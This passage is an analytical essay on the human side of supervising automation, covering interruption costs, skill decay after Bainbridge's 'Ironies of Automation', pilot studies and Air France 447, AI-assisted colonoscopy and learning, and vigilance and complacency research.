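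Watching a machine while it runs is also work, and that work may come at a bad time. Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied airline cockpits for NASA, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (1989). Many said that automation reduced their workload when it was already light and increased it when it was already heavy, a pattern Wiener called "clumsy automation". During a long cruise, the flight computer left them with little to do. Near the airport, a late runway change could force them to look down at a keypad and reprogram the computer when they most needed to look outside.

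A lower average workload can hide an increase in workload when the job is hardest. In a hypothetical four-hour flight that ends with a half-hour approach, flying by hand takes up 30% of the pilot's capacity during the cruise and 80% during the approach. With automation, the figures are 10% and 95%. Average workload falls from 36% to 21%, but the pilot's spare capacity during the approach shrinks from 20% to 5%. An airline that cut its crews because of the lower average would be making a mistake.

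Automation can still free people's attention. Olsen and Goodrich cite an experiment in which people drove a robot remotely while doing mental arithmetic. When the robot did more of the steering, they attempted many more problems and did slightly better on them, although the experiment had few participants. Wiener's objection is about when the free time comes. It matters most in work that can't wait, such as landing an aircraft, and little in work that can, such as reading a stack of mammograms.

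### What an interruption costs

An operator who turns to a machine must first work out what is going on. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a camera on its front. An operator who switches to it can see what is ahead, but has to remember or search for what is beside and behind it. If the robots are of different kinds, the operator must also recall what this one can do. Software that picks the next robot doesn't remove this effort and may add to it, because the operator doesn't know why it chose that robot. The operator has to do something similar when returning to the task they left.

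Even short interruptions can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had participants repeat a series of steps in a fixed order, with nothing on the screen to show which step came next. Occasionally, the task disappeared and they had to type some letters before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. People made no more mistakes than usual within the steps themselves.

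The delays seem to be much longer in office work. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. After an alert such as a new email, people spent nearly ten minutes on average on whatever it led to, then another 10 to 15 minutes before they were properly back at the original task. The interruption surely didn't cause all of that delay, since people who have already stopped working may choose to look at other things before they start again.

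The number of interventions matters separately from their length because each one interrupts the user's other work. Suppose a coding agent asks its user 12 questions a day. Each takes two minutes to answer, and the user then needs three minutes to get back into their own work. The questions take up an hour a day, but the user spends only 24 minutes of it answering them. Halving the number of questions would save 30 minutes, although a log of answering time would show a saving of only 12.

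But the user could save nearly as much time without a better agent. If the current agent asked its questions four at a time, the user would lose their place three times a day instead of 12, and the total would drop to 33 minutes. The agent would have to wait longer for answers or work on something else. The time lost to interruptions is therefore as much a reason to ask at convenient moments as to ask less.

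People can also make up for time lost to interruptions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of emails, and interrupted some of them with questions by phone or instant message. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, the interrupted participants finished faster than the others, with no measurable loss of quality. They also reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. The experiment lasted well under a day, so it doesn't show that anyone could keep up that pace for months. But it does suggest that counting lost minutes understates the burden of interruptions, because people partly compensate by working harder.

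The third premise therefore holds for many tasks, but halving the number of interventions doesn't necessarily halve the time lost to them. An operator who intervenes less often spends less time overall getting back to the other task, but has more to catch up on at each intervention, as we saw with the robot that runs for 19 minutes instead of nine. The extra time spent understanding the machine can use up some of the time saved.

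### Where the freed time goes

Radiologists seem to have plenty of uses for any time they save. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists, and that new guidelines extending screening to younger and older women will add to their work. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings in the AI group. If each reading takes a minute, which is only a guess, they saved roughly 800 hours. According to the medical journal AJMC, the trial's lead author said that radiologists could use such time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

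MASAI is evidence that more cancers can be found with fewer readings, but it didn't test whether this shortens queues for other patients. It counted readings rather than hours, and a reading may take longer when there are computer marks to consider. It also didn't track what the radiologists did with the rest of their day. In a service that is short of staff, it is still reasonable to hope that other patients would benefit.

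Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on discussions with ten of the laboratory's researchers and engineers, also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

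A growing backlog is a weaker objection to the fourth premise than it seems, because a laboratory's backlog can grow even as it tests more hypotheses. A laboratory that used to come up with five hypotheses a month and test four might, with AI, come up with 12 and test six. Its backlog would grow by six a month instead of one, but it would do 50% more testing and could choose the most promising ideas from a longer list. The backlog would be a problem if the extra hypotheses were worse and took time to sort through, or if scientists spent the seven hours they saved producing more hypotheses without testing more. The survey's figures don't show which of these cases applies, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates.

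People can also spend the freed time supervising more machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and who now contribute code faster and run more experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This may well be a good use of their time, but it doesn't reduce how often they are interrupted. Someone who starts three more agents because the first needs less attention has the same problem as the operator whose employer doubles the number of robots.

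It also matters who decides how the freed time is used. A hospital could use the radiologists' time to shorten its queues, or it could employ fewer radiologists. For a truck driver whose job disappears, "better use elsewhere" depends on whether there is another job to go to. The mining company's 15% saving is the same whether or not the people who used to do the work find other jobs, so it can't show whether the fourth premise is true for them.

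## What happens to skills that are rarely used

Automation can reduce how often people must intervene, but when it fails, someone may have to do a task that they haven't done for months, or have never done without help. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that better automation can make such tasks harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, but researchers have since tested her claims on pilots, doctors and programmers.

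### Bainbridge's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and occasionally take over.
2. Manual skill and usable knowledge both need practice, which watching doesn't provide.
3. Takeovers come when something has gone wrong, and an abnormal process takes more skill to control than a normal one.

Operators of reliable machines rarely intervene, so they will be poorly prepared when they have to, unless they practise in some other way. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

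The first premise comes from how designers work. A designer who considers operators unreliable will try to remove them, but has to leave them whatever tasks nobody knows how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of duties with little support for any of them. (Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch a quiet process for long, which is a separate problem.)

To support the second premise, Bainbridge describes operators moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators do this smoothly in a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the process swings back and forth. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades too, since people recall quickly only what they use often.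 Classroom lessons without exercises don't help much, because people also need to try things out and see the results.

Loss of skill matters more when a process is faulty, because the operator must then take unusual actions and should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, they are likely to be out of practice and busier than usual. They also don't know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and a sudden takeover allows no time for this. This problem is separate from loss of skill, since even a perfectly practised operator would have it.

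The first premise is hard to dispute for machines that people supervise. The third has exceptions, such as a driver who takes over at a planned motorway exit in good weather, but it is true of most emergencies. The second is less certain. Almost any skill fades eventually, but the premise depends on how much people lose between takeovers and whether supervising the task slows the loss.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Running the process by hand presumably kept those operators in practice.

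### Three meanings of "deskilling"

Bainbridge uses "deskilled" to describe a job that automation has reduced to monitoring. When people apply the word to workers, they can mean several things:

| | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | A pilot who once navigated well by radio beacon no longer can | The same pilot did better before a period with little practice |
| Never acquiring the skill | A programmer who has always had AI help can't find errors in code | Similar people who learned without AI do better |
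| Changed effort | A doctor used to having software point things out searches less carefully when it is off | The doctor does as well as before after simply trying harder, without retraining |

A poor test result could come from any of the three, but each calls for a different response. Refresher training suits a pilot whose skill has decayed, but a programmer who never learned to find errors needs a full course. The doctor may only need a reminder to look more carefully.

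Bainbridge's second premise is mainly about skills decaying, but she also foresaw that some operators would never acquire them. Former manual operators ran the automated plants of the early 1980s and could rely on the skills they had learned from manual work. Bainbridge warned against expecting later generations of operators to have those skills.

### How fast unused skills fade

Many experiments have measured skill decay by teaching people a task, keeping them from practising it and testing them later. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results of this kind. On average, performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person did worse on the later test than about 83% of people had done straight after training.

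The results say less about how quickly this happens. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year. People are unlikely to have regained skill after the first week without practising, so the studies with short and long gaps probably used different tasks. The figure for more than a year also rests on only three results. (The paper's abstract gives it as 1.4.)

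A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. It estimates that people lose about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy for each month without practice. They lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed they gained after about 13 months.

At that rate, an operator who takes over once a week loses only about 0.02 standard deviations of accuracy between takeovers, while one who takes over once a year loses nearly 1. Operators would therefore lose little skill if an improvement cut takeovers from weekly to monthly, but much more if it cut them from monthly to yearly. This assumes that each takeover fully restores the skill, which a few minutes of practice may not do.

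Mental skills seem to fade more than physical ones. In a meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found greater loss on tasks that demanded more thought.

The two analyses disagree about tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than open-ended tasks, but people retained them worse in the other analysis. Arthur and colleagues suspect that their result is misleading, because most of the open-ended tasks in their data were mental ones. It is therefore unclear whether people retain a well-rehearsed emergency checklist better than other skills.

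People also lost more skill when the test differed from the training, with a drop of 2.07 standard deviations compared with 0.94 when the two were similar, although the larger figure rests on only four results. If this is right, people may perform poorly when they have to take over from automation, since a real emergency may look quite unlike the exercise that prepared them for it.

The evidence for the second premise is good for skills that go completely unused. But 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories, and they excluded studies in which people practised during the gap, even mentally. Supervisors, by contrast, see the machine do the task every day, can follow along mentally and may sometimes do it by hand.

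### Pilots who mostly supervise

Airline pilots are a good group for testing whether supervising maintains skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which pilots learned to fly by instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Their handling of the aircraft held up well, but they got much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

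Casner and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. In a simulator, 16 Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours flew with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) off. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they strayed more than ten knots from their assigned speed on 15% of assignments, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away, a busy part of a flight. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

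The pilots did worse when they navigated by radio beacon, without the flight computer. All 16 had trained for this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still remembered how to work the equipment. But only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. The pilots made these errors because they had lost track of where they were or what came next.

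The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but were less good at working out what. For example, only nine of the 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator.

The most serious fault made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until they set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times. After the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said their regular training included practice with puzzling instruments did no better.

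Mental tasks therefore caused more trouble than hand control. It is less certain that the pilots had lost a skill, because the researchers tested them only once. Some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults, and three of the 16 said they had not had considerable training in it. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The size of the difference between hand and mental skills depends partly on which errors the researchers counted, because there is no obvious way to weigh a ten-knot deviation against a wrong heading.

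Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the computers are doing. During the flights, the researchers regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (a correlation of 0.76).

This fits their explanation, but a distracted pilot can also miss a turn they remember how to make. The correlation might therefore reflect attention during the test rather than how well pilots had followed along over the years. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same pilots at intervals over several years.

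The broad pattern is still believable because it matches both the 1971 study and the pooled experiments. It matters for supervisors because a takeover often begins with diagnosing a fault and choosing a response, which are mental tasks.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2012), the aircraft fell from its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet within four and a half minutes. The official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency.

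AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's account of how the accident began. Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, and their readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots were in charge, and one of them made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft.

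The pilot's inputs raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recover the aircraft. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports the BEA's conclusion that the crew probably never understood what was happening.

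The accident clearly illustrates Bainbridge's third premise. The automation handed over control because its instruments had failed, so the crew had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, at night and in turbulence. They were also at high altitude, where an aircraft needs delicate handling.

It is much weaker evidence that the copilots' skills had decayed. AVweb reports that neither had any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they may never have acquired the skill they needed. To show decay, we would need evidence that they could once have handled the same situation.

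Shock is another possible explanation. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA as saying that the "startle effect" and emotional shock could explain the pilot's excessive inputs, and that the lack of training made matters worse. Well-practised pilots can be startled too, although practice may help them recover. Most pilots in the simulator study got close to a stall when their airspeed readings failed, even though they knew they were in an experiment. This suggests such a fault is hard to handle even without much shock, although these pilots were flying a different aircraft and were near an airport.

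A single crash is also weak evidence of how often crews fail. We know about this one in such detail because it ended in disaster, and an investigation of one accident doesn't compare its crew with any others that lost their airspeed readings and flew on safely.

### Two colonoscopy studies

In medicine, researchers can measure performance before and after automation arrives. As we saw, software can help doctors find more adenomas during a colonoscopy. Two newer studies examined how the same doctors perform with the software off. Both used the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

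Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary and critique of the study, reports that adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline over three years in Japan.

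| | Poland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | Four | One |
| Period | Three months before and three months after AI arrived | Three years, with AI in half the examination rooms |
| Unassisted procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 2,356 |
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 earlier colonoscopies | No beginners, grouped by their detection rate before AI |
| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline |

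The fall in adenoma detection in Poland is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. One difference was that the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly.

But the total number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after AI was introduced, as Venet Osmani points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. So the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long they spent examining the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation. There were also too few procedures to follow each doctor separately.

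Even if AI caused the fall, skill decay probably isn't the reason. The doctors did 648 unassisted procedures in the later period, about four-fifths as many as before, so they were still practising regularly. They averaged 28 years' experience, and Osmani doubts that they could lose real skill in three months. A change in habits seems more likely. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. Doctors who carried that habit over to unassisted examinations would find fewer adenomas, even if they could still search as well as before when they tried.

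It is also unclear how much the fall matters to patients. Doctors found hardly any change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to compare. The doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths.

The Japanese study followed doctors for much longer. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived got better even at procedures done without it, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. It also lists weaknesses, including that developers of the software were on the study team.

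A more basic limitation is that half the rooms had no AI, so doctors had plenty of unassisted practice throughout. The study is good evidence that people can use automation for years without getting worse if they also keep working without it. Neither this study nor the Polish one shows what would happen if every room had AI and the system then failed, because the doctors in both kept doing some work without AI.

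The detection rate may be a poor measure. A letter responding to the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. More patients with cancer may also have ended up in the rooms without AI by chance, although the letter calls the groups well matched. The criticism concerns performance with the software on, so it isn't evidence of deskilling. But if the detection rate mostly counts small growths, it could hold steady while doctors get worse at finding the dangerous ones.

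The two results may be compatible, because a new tool could disrupt experienced doctors' habits for a few months without damaging their skill over several years. Differences in country, doctors and workload could also explain why the studies disagree. Sánchez classes the evidence for a loss of unassisted skill as a "signal", the review's term for findings from a single study or from designs open to confounding. That seems about right. A trial would be much more informative if it randomly assigned doctors to work with AI always, half the time or never, then tested them all without it.

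### People who are still learning

Experienced pilots and doctors learned their skills before automation arrived. Beginners may rely on it from the start, and several experiments have tested how this affects their learning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, alone or with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

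People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the other group. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. But the comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the group without AI kept fewer weak participants.

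The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension instead of fractions and again found a gap. People who had used AI solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for those who hadn't. The effect seems real, but the first experiment probably overestimated it.

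These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the participants can't have lost skills through long disuse. People who copied answers missed some practice, and they may also have tried less hard when they had to work alone. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in correct answers, so skipping could explain at most about half of the gap, and only if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest could come from missed practice or careless attempts. An operator in an emergency has a much stronger reason to try than someone who is paid the same whether or not they try.

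Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who had access to AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. These two groups worked under almost the same conditions, so the difference probably reflects who chose to work alone.

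The study doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the final problems came immediately. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that guided students through problems reduced the harm. They also cite a medical paper on "never-skilling", which means failing to develop an ability because AI took over the practice.

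Programming is becoming more like supervision, since programmers increasingly have to check code that AI writes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, where the study took place, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when AI code fails.

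The developers without AI probably learned more on average because they made more errors and had to fix them. This is close to Bainbridge's point that people develop usable knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Four of the 26 developers without AI didn't finish the second task, but the struggle that made the group less productive seems to have helped them learn.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions to see how people used the assistant. Four developers handed over all the coding. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Four others repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their errors, and they took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and better programmers may be more likely to ask good questions, so the scores don't show that the third group's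 method would work for everyone.

Participants also took the quiz straight after tasks that lasted at most 35 minutes, so the results can't show whether the AI group would catch up over months of work. They might learn the library the next time they used it, or keep delegating and never learn it.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Yao compared their records with the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds letting through people who used AI to support their practice and screening out those who used it to avoid practising. The study wasn't an experiment, and more motivated programmers may both practise more and use AI differently. But it illustrates why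 an employer can't judge skill from AI-assisted work alone, since two people can produce the same code with AI and differ greatly in what they could do without it.

If beginners do fail to acquire skills, the findings on experienced workers will be too optimistic for them. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result for hand-flying depends on pilots having mastered it at the start, and may not hold if training changes. All 16 of their pilots had learned to fly and navigate without the computers. A programmer who has delegated to AI since their first day has no earlier skill to recover, and would need to learn the job from the beginning before they could take over from a failing AI.

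## What happens to attention when little goes wrong

A supervisor can have all the skills a takeover requires and still fail because they don't notice that anything is wrong. Bainbridge thought this was likely, because even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm then has to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

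### Four failures on one night shift

People who rarely intervene can fail in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they often have the same result. For example, an operator might be supervising a chemical reactor at night while its cooling pipe slowly clogs. A controller keeps the temperature steady by adjusting a cooling valve.

People watching for rare events get worse at detecting them over time, which is called a vigilance decrement. For example, an operator who would have spotted a small dip on a flow gauge at the start of a shift misses it an hour later, even while looking at the gauge.

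Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. For example, an operator might do paperwork and hardly look at the gauge because the controller has worked all year. This could happen in the first five minutes of a shift.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a diagnostic program might attribute a rising temperature reading to a faulty sensor, and the operator might accept this even though a second gauge shows that the reactor is getting hotter. Or no alarm might sound, and the operator might assume that all is well even though the second gauge, in plain view, shows the rise.

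Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator who has lost it may respond to an alarm at once and still do the wrong thing. For example, an automatic controller may have spent the past hour opening a valve wider to make up for a clog. An operator who doesn't know this may try to open the valve further when it is already fully open.

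Bainbridge reports that in real plants, automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so the trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate.

The four failures can occur together, and complacency can clearly cause a loss of situation awareness. But they have different causes, so a rest may help an operator who misses the dip but not one who sees no reason to look.

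### Mackworth's clock

According to Noyes, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that military radar operators in the Second World War, who worked eight-hour shifts, missed many targets after a fairly short time. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the simpler task Mackworth used to study the problem. A pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip.

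People watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Performance fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered fully.

Two further groups had a second task while watching the clock. One waited for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. The other group watched a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. They knew to expect more signals then, but did no better. People could evidently improve mid-session, but knowing when to concentrate wasn't enough to make them do it.

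*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one laboratory, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50%. These losses are serious if every signal matters, but people still caught at least half at the end. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is therefore too strong if it means that watching is useless after that time. But a reliable plant may have one failure a year instead of 30 signals an hour, and these experiments can't show how well people watch for failures that rare.

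A watcher's detection rate may fall because they have become less able to tell signals from ordinary events, become stricter about what they report, or stopped looking for part of the time. The fall alone doesn't show which of these happened, but false alarms help to separate them. The table shows an invented watcher whose detection rate falls from 85% to 70%. It uses the standard model, in which signals and ordinary events each follow a bell curve.

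| | Signals detected | False alarms, as a share of ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% |
| Later, if less able to tell them apart | 70% | 5% |
| Later, if stricter about reporting | 70% | 1.5% |
| Later, if looking away 18% of the time | 70% | 4% |

Researchers measure the ability to tell signals apart by d′, the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. Here d′ starts at 2.7. It stays there if the watcher only becomes stricter, and falls to 2.2 if they become less able to tell the events apart. Looking away also lowers the calculated d′, to 2.3, even though the watcher's eyesight and judgement are no worse. *The vigilance decrement* points out that periods without attention are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two changes.

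Experiments have given conflicting results about the cause since 1963, when one team found that watchers became stricter about what they reported and another found that they became less able to detect the signal. Some early researchers thought the pace of events explained the difference, with strictness mattering more when events are slow. Recent work casts doubt on the loss of ability, partly because people in many experiments make very few false alarms. The cause matters for the reactor because an instruction to report doubtful cases might help an operator who sees the dip and decides it isn't worth reporting, but it won't help one who isn't looking.

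### Boredom or exhaustion

The two main explanations for why detection declines are boredom and exhaustion. Watching may give people too little to do, so their minds drift, or it may be hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than people can restore it. Giving the watcher more to do should improve detection if the cause is boredom, but worsen it if the cause is exhaustion.

Mackworth's results don't settle whether attention declines because of exhaustion or boredom. The exhaustion theory predicts full recovery after a break, but a break also relieves boredom. The effect of the telephone message is harder for the theory to explain, since a few words can't restore a depleted capacity, though they might persuade a tired person to make an extra effort for a while.

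*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested a version of the boredom theory, in which repetition makes people respond without thinking. For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as factory inspectors, viewing 20 images of parts a minute. One part in 20 was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and held back for damaged ones, a task that other researchers had designed to make responding automatic. If mindlessness causes the decline in attention, the second task should feel less demanding and less stressful.

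Students rated the workload of both versions almost identically, near the upper end of the scale, and reported similar stress. Detection declined in both versions, but less in the one that was supposed to promote mindlessness.

This is good evidence that a quiet watch is not easy, but weaker evidence that exhaustion causes the decline. Only 16 students rated the workload of each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them. Both versions scored much higher than a card-sorting task, but the card sorters worked for only four minutes. A boring task can also feel demanding because people have to keep forcing their attention back to it. The students reported less engagement than the card sorters, as we would expect if they were bored.

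In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose a third explanation, that people's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload falls. An operator on a quiet shift would then have less attention available when an alarm sounds, even if they were well rested. If this theory is right, moderate work before an emergency should help an operator more than a long, easy spell would, while on the exhaustion theory the work should leave them with less capacity.

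### When the machine is usually right

Most of Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch, but people who supervise automation usually have other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions. They also had to notice the malfunctions it missed.

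The researchers varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability.

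Tired eyes or a hard-to-read display are unlikely to explain the poor detection, which appeared when other tasks competed for attention and the automation behaved steadily. Detection also doesn't always drop sharply within half an hour, even when people have nothing to do but watch.

The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and some people in the constant-reliability group had automation that was consistently poor. Even so, the result is often taken to mean that people stop checking very reliable machines. Steady behaviour may itself reduce checking, because nothing happens to make people reconsider how often they look.

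People can also rely on an aid when the evidence against it is in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Automation bias therefore includes giving an aid's advice too much weight when other evidence is available, as well as failing to check it.

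An aid can make people worse at catching the cases it gets wrong and still improve the average result. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found more cancers with software support.

### When rare checks are the right choice

Someone with several things to watch should spend little time on those that rarely go wrong, and will then miss some failures even with the best possible strategy. For this reason, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that researchers can't conclude from a missed failure alone that someone was complacent and should have checked more often.

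A simple model shows why. Suppose an operator looks at a gauge at regular intervals. Each look takes some attention away from other work, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed does some damage. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between looks. The total cost per minute is therefore

cost of a look / interval + failures per minute × damage per minute × interval / 2

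This is lowest when

interval = √(2 × cost of a look / (failures per minute × damage per minute))

Suppose an operator loses one unit for each look at a machine and ten units for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. If the machine fails every 20 minutes on average, the operator should look every two minutes to minimize the total loss. If it fails 100 times less often, the operator should look every 20 minutes. If an experimenter counts failures as missed when they go unnoticed for more than five minutes, the operator will miss none in the first case but three-quarters in the second, despite checking at the ideal rate in both.

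The objection is correct that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, but this doesn't generally justify giving up checks. In the model, when failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes only ten times longer. If each unnoticed minute of failure also does 100 times as much damage, the best interval goes back to two minutes.

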